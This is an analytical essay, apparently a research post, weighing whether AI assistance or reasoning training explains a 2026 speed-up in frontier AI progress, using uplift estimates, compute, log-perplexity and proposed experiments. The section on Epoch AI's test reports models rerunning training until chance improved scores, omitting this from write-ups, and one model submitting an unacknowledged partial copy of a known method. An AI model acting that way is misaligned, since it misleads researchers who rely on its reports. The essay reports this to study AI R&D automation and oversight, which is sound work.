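| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
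|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes with whether code can replace other work. If code is of little use without other work, people will write eight times as much only when writing it takes very little time, which leaves them a lot of time for everything else. If code can replace other work, people switch to coding, so a much smaller gain per hour is enough for the same increase. The amount of code people choose to write is therefore better evidence of uplift than how much faster they write it.

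The assumption about quality is the weak point, because AI might speed up simple, low-stakes code much more than difficult code. That would reduce the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, the uplift is only 1.84 to 2.08. Output rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of this growth, because AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period and the newer models aren't much wordier.

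Some of the extra code is also barely useful, like the dashboard mentioned earlier. METR staff have used AI to diagram how a project's tasks depend on one another, and to redo all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. After accounting for all this, Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, with no help outside coding. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

In November 2026 a METR pilot found that Claude Fable 5 had an advantage of 1.8 times over Opus 4.6. The gain over having no AI should be larger. If Opus 4.6 had doubled people's output, which was the typical self-report in METR's survey that spring, the combined gain would be 3.6 times. But this estimate combines a pilot with a survey of different people, so it is little better than a guess.

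Anthropic's staff give much higher numbers. In March 2026, their median answer was that AI had raised their output fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this means the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but technical employees who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The essay calls this very unlikely and gives a rough estimate of about 1.55 times instead. By November, staff were informally reporting a multiplier of about 12.

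The next table uses the same assumptions as before, that half of progress comes from algorithms and that labour and experiment compute matter equally.

| Estimate | Period | Uplift | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess | Spring 2026 | 1.55 | 1.12 |
| Code output, up 5.8-fold | First quarter of 2026 | 2.4 | 1.28 |
| Kwa's central estimate | Second quarter of 2026 | 2.5 | 1.29 |
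| Code output, up 8-fold | Second quarter of 2026 | 2.8 | 1.34 |
| Anthropic's staff survey | March 2026 | 4 | 1.50 |
| Informal staff reports | Autumn 2026 | 12 | 2.23 |

If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone must make it 1.72 times as fast. That requires an uplift of about 6, more than twice what the code figures suggest. If the true speed-up is 1.4, as in METR's estimate for all developers, 80% of the increase requires an uplift of only 2.7. The public evidence on uplift is therefore compatible with METR's view of the cause if the speed-up is at the low end of its range. It's harder to reconcile with both central estimates, unless AI helps a great deal with work other than code, or helped much more by October than in the spring.

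Data from OpenAI make a large effect look less likely. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, pointed to figures the company published in November. Its researchers' use of AI tools had risen about 900% since July, and a naive reading of the chart for code per person suggests an eightfold gain. Yet the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If AI had nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, one would expect something similar at OpenAI, whose models are not far behind. Researchers might be running better experiments instead of more of them, which a count wouldn't show. Still, if they produce eight times the code but run about the same number of experiments, something other than coding is probably limiting them.

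### Cotra's case for a tenfold uplift

Cotra reasons in the other direction, estimating the uplift from the speed-up. The estimate starts from the earlier calculation that doubling overall progress takes an uplift of four to nine. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Hiring can't make up the difference, because the number of people is growing no faster than before. After several months of faster progress, Cotra puts the uplift needed today at perhaps 10.

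This is much more than a team ten times as large would achieve. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside, and thinks Anthropic probably could not have got the same effect however many people it hired. If better models keep increasing the speedup, progress could compound very quickly.

Cotra finds some reassurance in the staff reports of about 12, which are close to 10. I give these reports little weight, because people who reported gains of this size to METR had overstated them in both cases where METR could inspect the finished work. The rest of the argument assumes that AI caused the doubling, which is what we're trying to find out. Someone who doesn't believe a tenfold uplift is possible can apply the same reasoning in reverse and conclude that the speed-up is less than twofold or that AI's share of it is smaller than METR thinks.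 Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report.

The uplift needed for a doubling also depends on the formula used. Kwa guessed that it is only 3.5, largely because that calculation covers research progress and leaves out larger training runs, which account for half of overall progress.

### Who paid for the experiments?

More productive researchers have more ideas to test, so a sensible lab buys them more chips. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR credited AI with gains that came from this extra compute. Tadepalli uses the earlier formula for algorithmic progress with Greenblatt's weights, 0.55 for research labour and 0.45 for research compute.

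A lab should keep buying chips until the last one is worth only what it costs. If the price per chip stays the same, this means raising research compute, $K$, by the same factor as the uplift, $U$. Suppose AI triples what researchers get done and the lab triples its research compute. Algorithms then improve three times as fast, compared with 1.83 times from AI alone and 1.64 times from the added compute alone. Measured in logarithms, AI accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to compute, and leaves 20% for everything else.

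METR's statement about training compute doesn't answer this, because training runs and experiments use separate budgets. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, also lists remarks by the Anthropic researchers METR interviewed. One said they could "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. Another said they were now held up only by ideas and compute, no longer by code.

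Chip prices probably don't stay constant, though, as Tadepalli concedes. A lab that wants more chips for research has to buy them in a tight market or take them from training or from paying customers. If each doubling of research compute makes the next chip 2.5 times as costly, the lab should raise $K$ only by a factor of about $U^{0.29}$, and AI's share of the credit rises back to 80%. Tadepalli considers a rise in price that steep unlikely. METR's figure would also hold if labour had a weight of about 90%, but Epoch AI estimates that the labs spend less on staff than on research compute.

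Part of this dispute is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, METR could fairly credit AI with both the faster researchers and the chips. If Anthropic would have bought the chips anyway, their contribution should be credited to compute. The second case is plausible, because Todd estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, which would pay for a lot of hardware even without faster researchers.

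Tadepalli's case also has a gap. Research compute was already growing quickly before October 2025, and that growth is part of the baseline, so compute can explain an acceleration only if it started growing *faster*. Tadepalli infers this change from what a sensible company would do and has no figures for what Anthropic did.

### Larger models, new hardware and hiring

Anthropic also gained a large new supply of compute in late 2025 from Amazon's Project Rainier, a cluster with about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Mythos was a new and larger family of models, and moving up a size gives a lab a one-off gain that may have nothing to do with faster research.

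METR found that training compute didn't grow faster, which makes model size a weaker explanation but doesn't rule it out. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview might have been on the compute trend while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. A company can train a very large model one quarter and smaller ones the next without changing its average. The public Opus models then improved at almost 35 points a year, faster than the Mythos line at 27 to 29, perhaps because Anthropic trained them on the larger model's output. They can't keep improving faster than the Mythos line without overtaking it, so some of the recent pace may be temporary.

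The amount of computing used in training seems to explain less of the recent progress than many people assumed. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, each took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and many took far less. If so, much of the gain must have come from better methods and data, which is equally consistent with AI assistance and with good human research.

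Not all the employees METR quoted credited AI. Two of eleven mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the largest factor. Another favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

OpenAI's recent history shows how easily one could mistake such factors for AI's help. On 24 November METR published an analysis of a sudden improvement in the company's pretraining. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, replied that OpenAI's catch-up in pretraining, described in the previous section, largely explains it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from about March 2026, when the improvement began, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Ordinary human work, released together and followed by a few larger training runs, would look much like an acceleration. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that METR should have tested this explanation first.

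### What a reasoning-model account would need

The second speed-up may have the same cause as the first. nostalgebraist (2024) argued this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of notes, after METR's report came out. In this account, the 2024 speed-up was a speed-up at OpenAI, which overtook the other labs and so became the frontier. Anthropic's own models show no break that year, but they show one of about the same size in late 2025, after which Anthropic became the frontier. Each lab has doubled its pace once, and if reasoning training explains OpenAI's doubling, it could also explain Anthropic's.

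METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, includes the benefits of reasoning training for the industry as a whole but might include few of them for Anthropic. The 1.9 figure would then compare Anthropic before and after it adopted reasoning training on a large scale. METR's lower estimate for all developers fits this reasonably well, since a lab that is partly catching up speeds up more than the industry does.

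But Anthropic's old pace of roughly 15 points a year was already about the same as that of the industry's reasoning models, and more than twice the 6 points a year of the older kind of model. If Anthropic had missed out on the reasoning method, it should have been slower. The delay also needs explaining, because Anthropic released a reasoning model in February 2025 but its progress didn't speed up until the autumn. A chip shortage could explain this, and Project Rainier would have ended the shortage at about the right time.

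More reinforcement learning of the same kind could hardly have been enough to explain the speedup from 15 points a year to 29. By the earlier rough estimate, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 3.3 points, so the speedup would take about four extra tenfold increases within a year. Since total training compute didn't grow faster, those increases would have to come from giving reinforcement learning a larger share of it. A share that started at 1% can grow tenfold only twice before it reaches 100%. So Anthropic must have found a much better way to do this training, a much better supply of tasks, or a pretrained model that gained far more from the training.

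The last of these has some support. A commenter on Lifland's post concluded from Anthropic's newly published charts that Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5, share the same pretraining. If that's right, any gains in Mythos 5 over Mythos Preview came from training after pretraining, as OpenAI's gains did between o1 and GPT-5.

METR is the only outside group that could have recognised such a change, because it saw Anthropic's internal figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each. It still attributed most of the current pace to AI. A better training method doesn't contradict that, since researchers may have found it sooner with Claude's help. Reasoning training is a rival explanation only if they would have found the method at about the same time without Claude.

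## What measurements would tell the two explanations apart?

The best test would be an experiment in which a lab gave stronger models to randomly chosen research teams and measured how much more those teams improved the next model than other teams did. No lab has published one. The most useful existing evidence is how well models predict text. It supports reasoning training as the cause of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025, but it doesn't show what has happened since. Attempts to identify who made individual advances have found few made by AI, though they miss most of the ways AI helps people.

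### How each cause feeds the other

Reasoning training gave researchers useful programming assistants, which now help them write the tasks and code for training the next reasoning models. So reasoning training raises scores directly, because the trained model solves more problems, and indirectly, because the lab's staff get more done with it. This help could speed up all research, including pretraining, or it could mainly improve reasoning training.

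Each explanation therefore concerns a different imaginary lab. To test the AI-assistance explanation, we would compare a real lab with one that does the same research without AI help. To test the reasoning-model explanation, we would compare it with one that has the same AI help but must train its models the old way. Here is an invented example, in ECI points a year:

| | Old training | Reasoning training |
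|---|---|---|
| Without AI help | 8 | 14 |
| With AI help | 9 | 20 |

For example, a lab with both AI help and reasoning training might gain 20 points a year. It would gain 6 fewer without AI help and 11 fewer without reasoning training. Those losses add up to 17, but the two causes together add only 12 points a year, because 5 of those points require both causes and are counted twice. A figure such as METR's 80% depends partly on which cause is credited with such shared gains.

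Dates help a little in separating the two causes, because a model can't speed up research before it exists. But a model can help produce the next one within months, so dates alone can't separate the causes for long.

### Progress in predicting text

A pretrained model's average error in predicting the next token of new text is called its loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and we look up the probability it gave to the fourth. Over a text of $N$ tokens, the log-perplexity is

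$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token $x_i$ given the tokens before it. A lower loss means the model assigns the right token a higher probability, typically $e^{-0.91}$, or 40%, at a loss of 0.91 and 47% at a loss of 0.76.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI developers use this measure to compare their models and agree on safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also published the company's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training.

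The measure suits our question because, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. If reasoning training alone sped up progress, log-perplexity should have kept falling at its old rate while the ECI rose faster. If AI help sped up research in general, log-perplexity should have started to fall faster too. (AI help that went only into reasoning training would leave it unchanged.)

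For 2024 and 2025, the results favour reasoning training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these figures from Kaplan's reply to Pachocki:

| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o without predicting text any better. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 and scored 12 points lower. The equal figures for GPT-4o and o1 also support SemiAnalysis' claim that OpenAI built both on the same pretrained model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning.

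OpenAI's log-perplexity began to fall 7.1 times as fast in February 2026, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. It had been falling by about 0.022 a year and then fell by 0.156 a year.

The AI-assistance explanation predicts a change in this direction, but this change is far too large for AI help alone to explain. If log-perplexity falls by a fixed amount with each doubling of effective compute, then on the same assumptions as before, making overall progress 7.1 times as fast would require an uplift of about 170. Nobody at any lab has reported an uplift close to that.

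The old rate was also unusually slow. By the figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, a drop of 0.08 in roughly a year. The 2026 rate is only about twice that. Much of the sevenfold change therefore probably comes from the long slowdown between those two periods, which fits gw's argument that OpenAI was catching up on neglected pretraining. Even a doubling would require an uplift of eight or nine if AI were the only cause.

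Training compute is the main confounder. A larger training run lowers log-perplexity even without any new ideas, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. The measurement may also be misleading. Mowshowitz mentions that the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, that the test sample is small, and that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Newer models may also have trained on more code, which would make them better at predicting code in particular.

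The ECI shows no matching break. This may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, a hypothesis from METR reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model's score would then depend on both that skill and its pretraining, so one could jump while the score rises steadily.

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published, could provide a second test. 机器之心 reports that the curve drops sharply at an unreleased model from November 2026. But each lab measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes. Labs can also shift the numbers by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test.

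### Separating pretraining from everything after it

A more informative test uses both log-perplexity and the ECI. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, took 19 reasoning models whose developers had published the networks themselves, so that anyone can run them. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the log-perplexity $\ell$ of each one's pretrained model and fitted

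$$\text{ECI} = a + b\,\ell + c\,t$$

where $t$ is the release date. The coefficient $c$ is how fast scores rise among models that predict text equally well. It came to 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress came from something other than better prediction. Results were similar for code, web text and other material, which makes the worry about testing on code less serious.

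The half that doesn't come from prediction includes longer thinking and anything the models learned by copying stronger models' answers, as well as reasoning training. AI help could also have contributed to both halves. The same fit would be more informative for a leading lab, with separate estimates for the periods before and after late 2025. If the lab had only found a better way to do reasoning training, $c$ should rise and $\ell$ should keep its old trend after adjusting for compute. If AI had sped up research in general, $\ell$ should also fall faster than that trend.

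### Comparing laboratories

Labs that use more AI help should speed up more if that help is the cause. If reasoning training is the cause, each lab should speed up when it scales that training, whatever tools its staff use. In the only public comparison, by nostalgebraist, OpenAI's pace doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Anthropic's speedup is visible in ordinary ECI scores, without the company's internal data.

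The new loss figures make it less likely that Anthropic simply adopted reasoning training late. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update (often called 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses, according to oaoage, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140. That gain of 10 points in eight months, or about 15 a year, equals Anthropic's overall pace at the time. So in 2024 Anthropic was already getting nearly all its gains from training after pretraining. A large increase in the scale of that training could still have come later.

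A better comparison would also measure how much each lab uses AI. Suppose a lab that uses AI heavily goes from 15 points a year to 29, while a lab with the same training methods and little AI help goes from 14 to 20. The first lab's rate rose by 14 points and the second's by 6, which leaves 8 points for AI help. A lab like the second would be hard to find, because there are only a few leading developers and they adopted heavy reinforcement learning and AI assistants at about the same time.

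Developers of open models might serve as a rough substitute, because they can't use the leading labs' unreleased models. Epoch AI gets 16.6 points a year for the whole frontier, using the method that gave Ivanov 13.3 for open models. (The 14 points used earlier came from a different calculation.) The frontier thus improved about a quarter faster, which leaves room for only a modest advantage from better private assistants. But open developers can buy the same public assistants, learn from leading models' answers and copy published ideas, so if AI helped the leading labs, some of the benefit would have reached open developers too.

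### Who made each advance?

One can also classify improvements by whether people or AI systems made them. In April 2026 METR did this for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a target loss as fast as possible on eight chips. It published the classification in *Notes*, its series of rough research updates. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

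METR's researcher used Claude Code to go through the changes behind each record and graded how original they were. Techniques that contributors imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, techniques they adapted made it 3.0 times as fast, and newly invented ones 1.6 times. These factors multiply. Shallow and moderate ideas together contributed a factor of about 21. One of these ideas was a switch to a newly released library, which sped up training by 30%.

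Only four of the 77 records credited an AI agent, all between late 2025 and early 2026 and all alongside a human. One agent found that the software had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. None of the four counted as a deep idea or a breakthrough. This is weak evidence about AI's limits, because most human records weren't deep either. If one human record in five were deep, four records at that rate would include no deep ideas 41% of the time.

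The contest also records only successes, not how many attempts failed, how much computation the agents used, or whether a person who received sole credit had help from a chatbot. And credit for an improvement doesn't measure how much time the AI saved, which would be a week if a person would have found the same improvement a week later.

A more basic problem is that everyone in the contest uses the same training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of yearly recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs and training settings cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a log scale, data account for about two thirds of the gain. A lab could get a lot of AI help with collecting and filtering text, and none of it would show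 up in a contest like this one.

Small experiments can also be a poor guide to an idea's value. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of $10^{20}$ operations and 4 times as efficient in one of $10^{25}$. Someone who measured advances at the small scale would give the design's inventor almost no credit.

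### Can AI invent a training method by itself?

Epoch AI tested whether AI could do the whole job. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked two models to invent a technique for training after pretraining. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method human researchers had recently developed in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access.

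GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. Because it slowed training, it achieved only 15% at equal running time, apparently by reusing older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described as fishing for better results. Their write-ups barely mentioned the reruns, if at all, so researchers had to check everything themselves.

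Newer models that probably had the SDPO paper in their training data did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with an unacknowledged partial copy of SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble implementing a known idea as well as finding a new one. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also reaches a negative conclusion from two case studies, and points out that most tests of AI research cover only narrow tasks with easily checked results.

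These results make it unlikely that AI working alone drove progress up to mid-2026. They don't rule out a large effect from AI working under people's direction, and the AI-assistance explanation requires only that. A researcher can choose the idea, have a model write the code and discard the bad results. Epoch AI's test also used a single human invention, so another might have been easier or harder for the models to match.

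### Random access to stronger models

Ho and Whitfill, researchers at Epoch AI, argue that the debate about AI speeding up its own development relies on shaky data and that experiments are the best way to get better data. A lab could run such an experiment whenever it finishes a new model. For two months, half the research teams, chosen at random, would get the new model and the rest would keep the old one. If AI assistance explains the faster progress, teams with the new model should find many more improvements. If reasoning training drives progress and the assistants matter little, the difference should be small.

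It would be better to score the teams by how much each one's finished work improves the next model at a fixed amount of compute than by lines of code, which are a poor measure for the reasons given earlier. The people judging the work would not know which assistant each team had.

Whether such a trial can work depends on its size. Suppose teams' output varies enough that about two thirds of them fall within a factor of 1.8 of the typical team. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the lab would need roughly this many teams in each group:

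| True uplift from the new model | Teams per group |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 35 |
| 1.2 | 173 |

So one lab could detect a large effect but probably not a small one. It could use individual researchers as the units instead, but they share code and ideas, which would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect.

Shared chips cause another problem. If faster teams take chips from the others, they slow the comparison group down and the new model looks better than it is. If every team has a fixed allowance, the trial leaves out the extra compute that a lab would normally buy for more productive researchers. The lab could solve both problems by assigning the model and extra chips separately, so that some teams get both, some get only one and some get neither. That would also help settle Tadepalli's dispute with METR over how much research compute contributes to progress.

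METR's pilot comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 is a step in this direction. To estimate the total gain over having no AI, a lab would have to chain such comparisons from one model to the next, and errors would accumulate.

The other what-if question, how fast progress would have been with the same AI help but without the new training, needs a different experiment. A lab could apply Patel and Han's design to whole training pipelines by taking its pretrained models from 2024, 2025 and 2026 and giving each one the later training used in each of those years. If the 2024 pretrained model with 2026 training scored almost as well as the 2026 model, most of the gain would have come from later training. The lab could then repeat the 2026 training using only tasks that people had written without AI help, and see how much of the gain disappeared. This would be expensive, but the results can't be worked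 out from public figures.

### What companies would have to publish

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking how much AI research AI systems do, what effect this has, and whether people can still oversee it. Several deal with oversight, such as how often AI systems sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour. These are the most relevant to the cause of the speed-up:

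| Metric | Possible sign of AI help | Other reasons for the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a fixed score | Falls faster | People find better methods, including reasoning training |
| How researchers spend their time | Less coding, more checking | A change in the kind of project |
| Number of researchers | Falls while progress continues | Budget cuts, staff leaving |
| How the lab uses its compute | More goes to running models internally | Reasoning models write more for each task |
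| Compute's share of research spending | Rises | Higher revenue, larger training runs |

The last column shows why Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together. Most of the metrics measure how much AI a lab uses, and a lab can use a lot of AI without progressing much faster. Companies can fairly easily report headcount, how they use compute, and compute's share of their spending. Tracking researchers' time automatically would take more work and raise privacy problems.

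Epoch AI has also listed over sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far current systems automate each one, from 0 to 5. With this list, researchers could measure uplift task by task instead of guessing how much coding matters. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. It includes a first set of Anthropic's figures.

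Companies would have to disclose more before outsiders could separate the two explanations. For every major model, they would need to publish the pretrained model's loss, the compute used for pretraining and for reinforcement learning, scores with and without written reasoning, and the date staff first got access. They would also need to say how many training tasks AI had written. With several years of such data, outsiders could check whether pretraining improved faster at equal compute, and whether it did so soon after staff received better assistants.

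Publishing these measurements can help competitors. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's loss figures give competitors a clearer view of its position, and Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence to avoid speeding up other developers. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, and that governments release industry-wide totals. But totals would be of little use for telling the two explanations apart, because the best evidence is in the differences between labs and the order of events inside each one.

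| Measurement | If reasoning training is the cause | If AI help is the cause | Result so far | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity at equal compute | Falls at its old rate | Falls faster | Nearly flat at OpenAI to late 2025, steep from February 2026, but without a correction for compute | Catching up, changes in test or data |
| ECI at fixed log-perplexity | Rises faster | Rises faster, along with better prediction | 6.9 points a year in open models | Models copy stronger ones |
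| Scores without written reasoning | Rise at their old pace | Rise faster | About one doubling a year since 2019 | Wide margins of error |
| Comparison of labs | Each speeds up when it scales reinforcement learning | Heavy users of AI speed up most | OpenAI sped up in 2024, Anthropic in late 2025 | Few labs, and both changes came together |
| Authors of advances | Mostly people | AI's share grows | AI agents shared credit for 4 of 77 NanoGPT records | Hidden help, small scale |
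| AI inventing a method alone | Failure expected | Success would imply a large effect, but failure proves little | At best 15% of a human method's gain | One invention tested |
| Random access to stronger models | Small difference | Large difference | No published trial on a lab's own model research | Shared ideas and chips, few teams |
| New training on old pretrained models | Most of the gain remains with human-written tasks | Much of the gain needs AI-written tasks | No published test | Cost |
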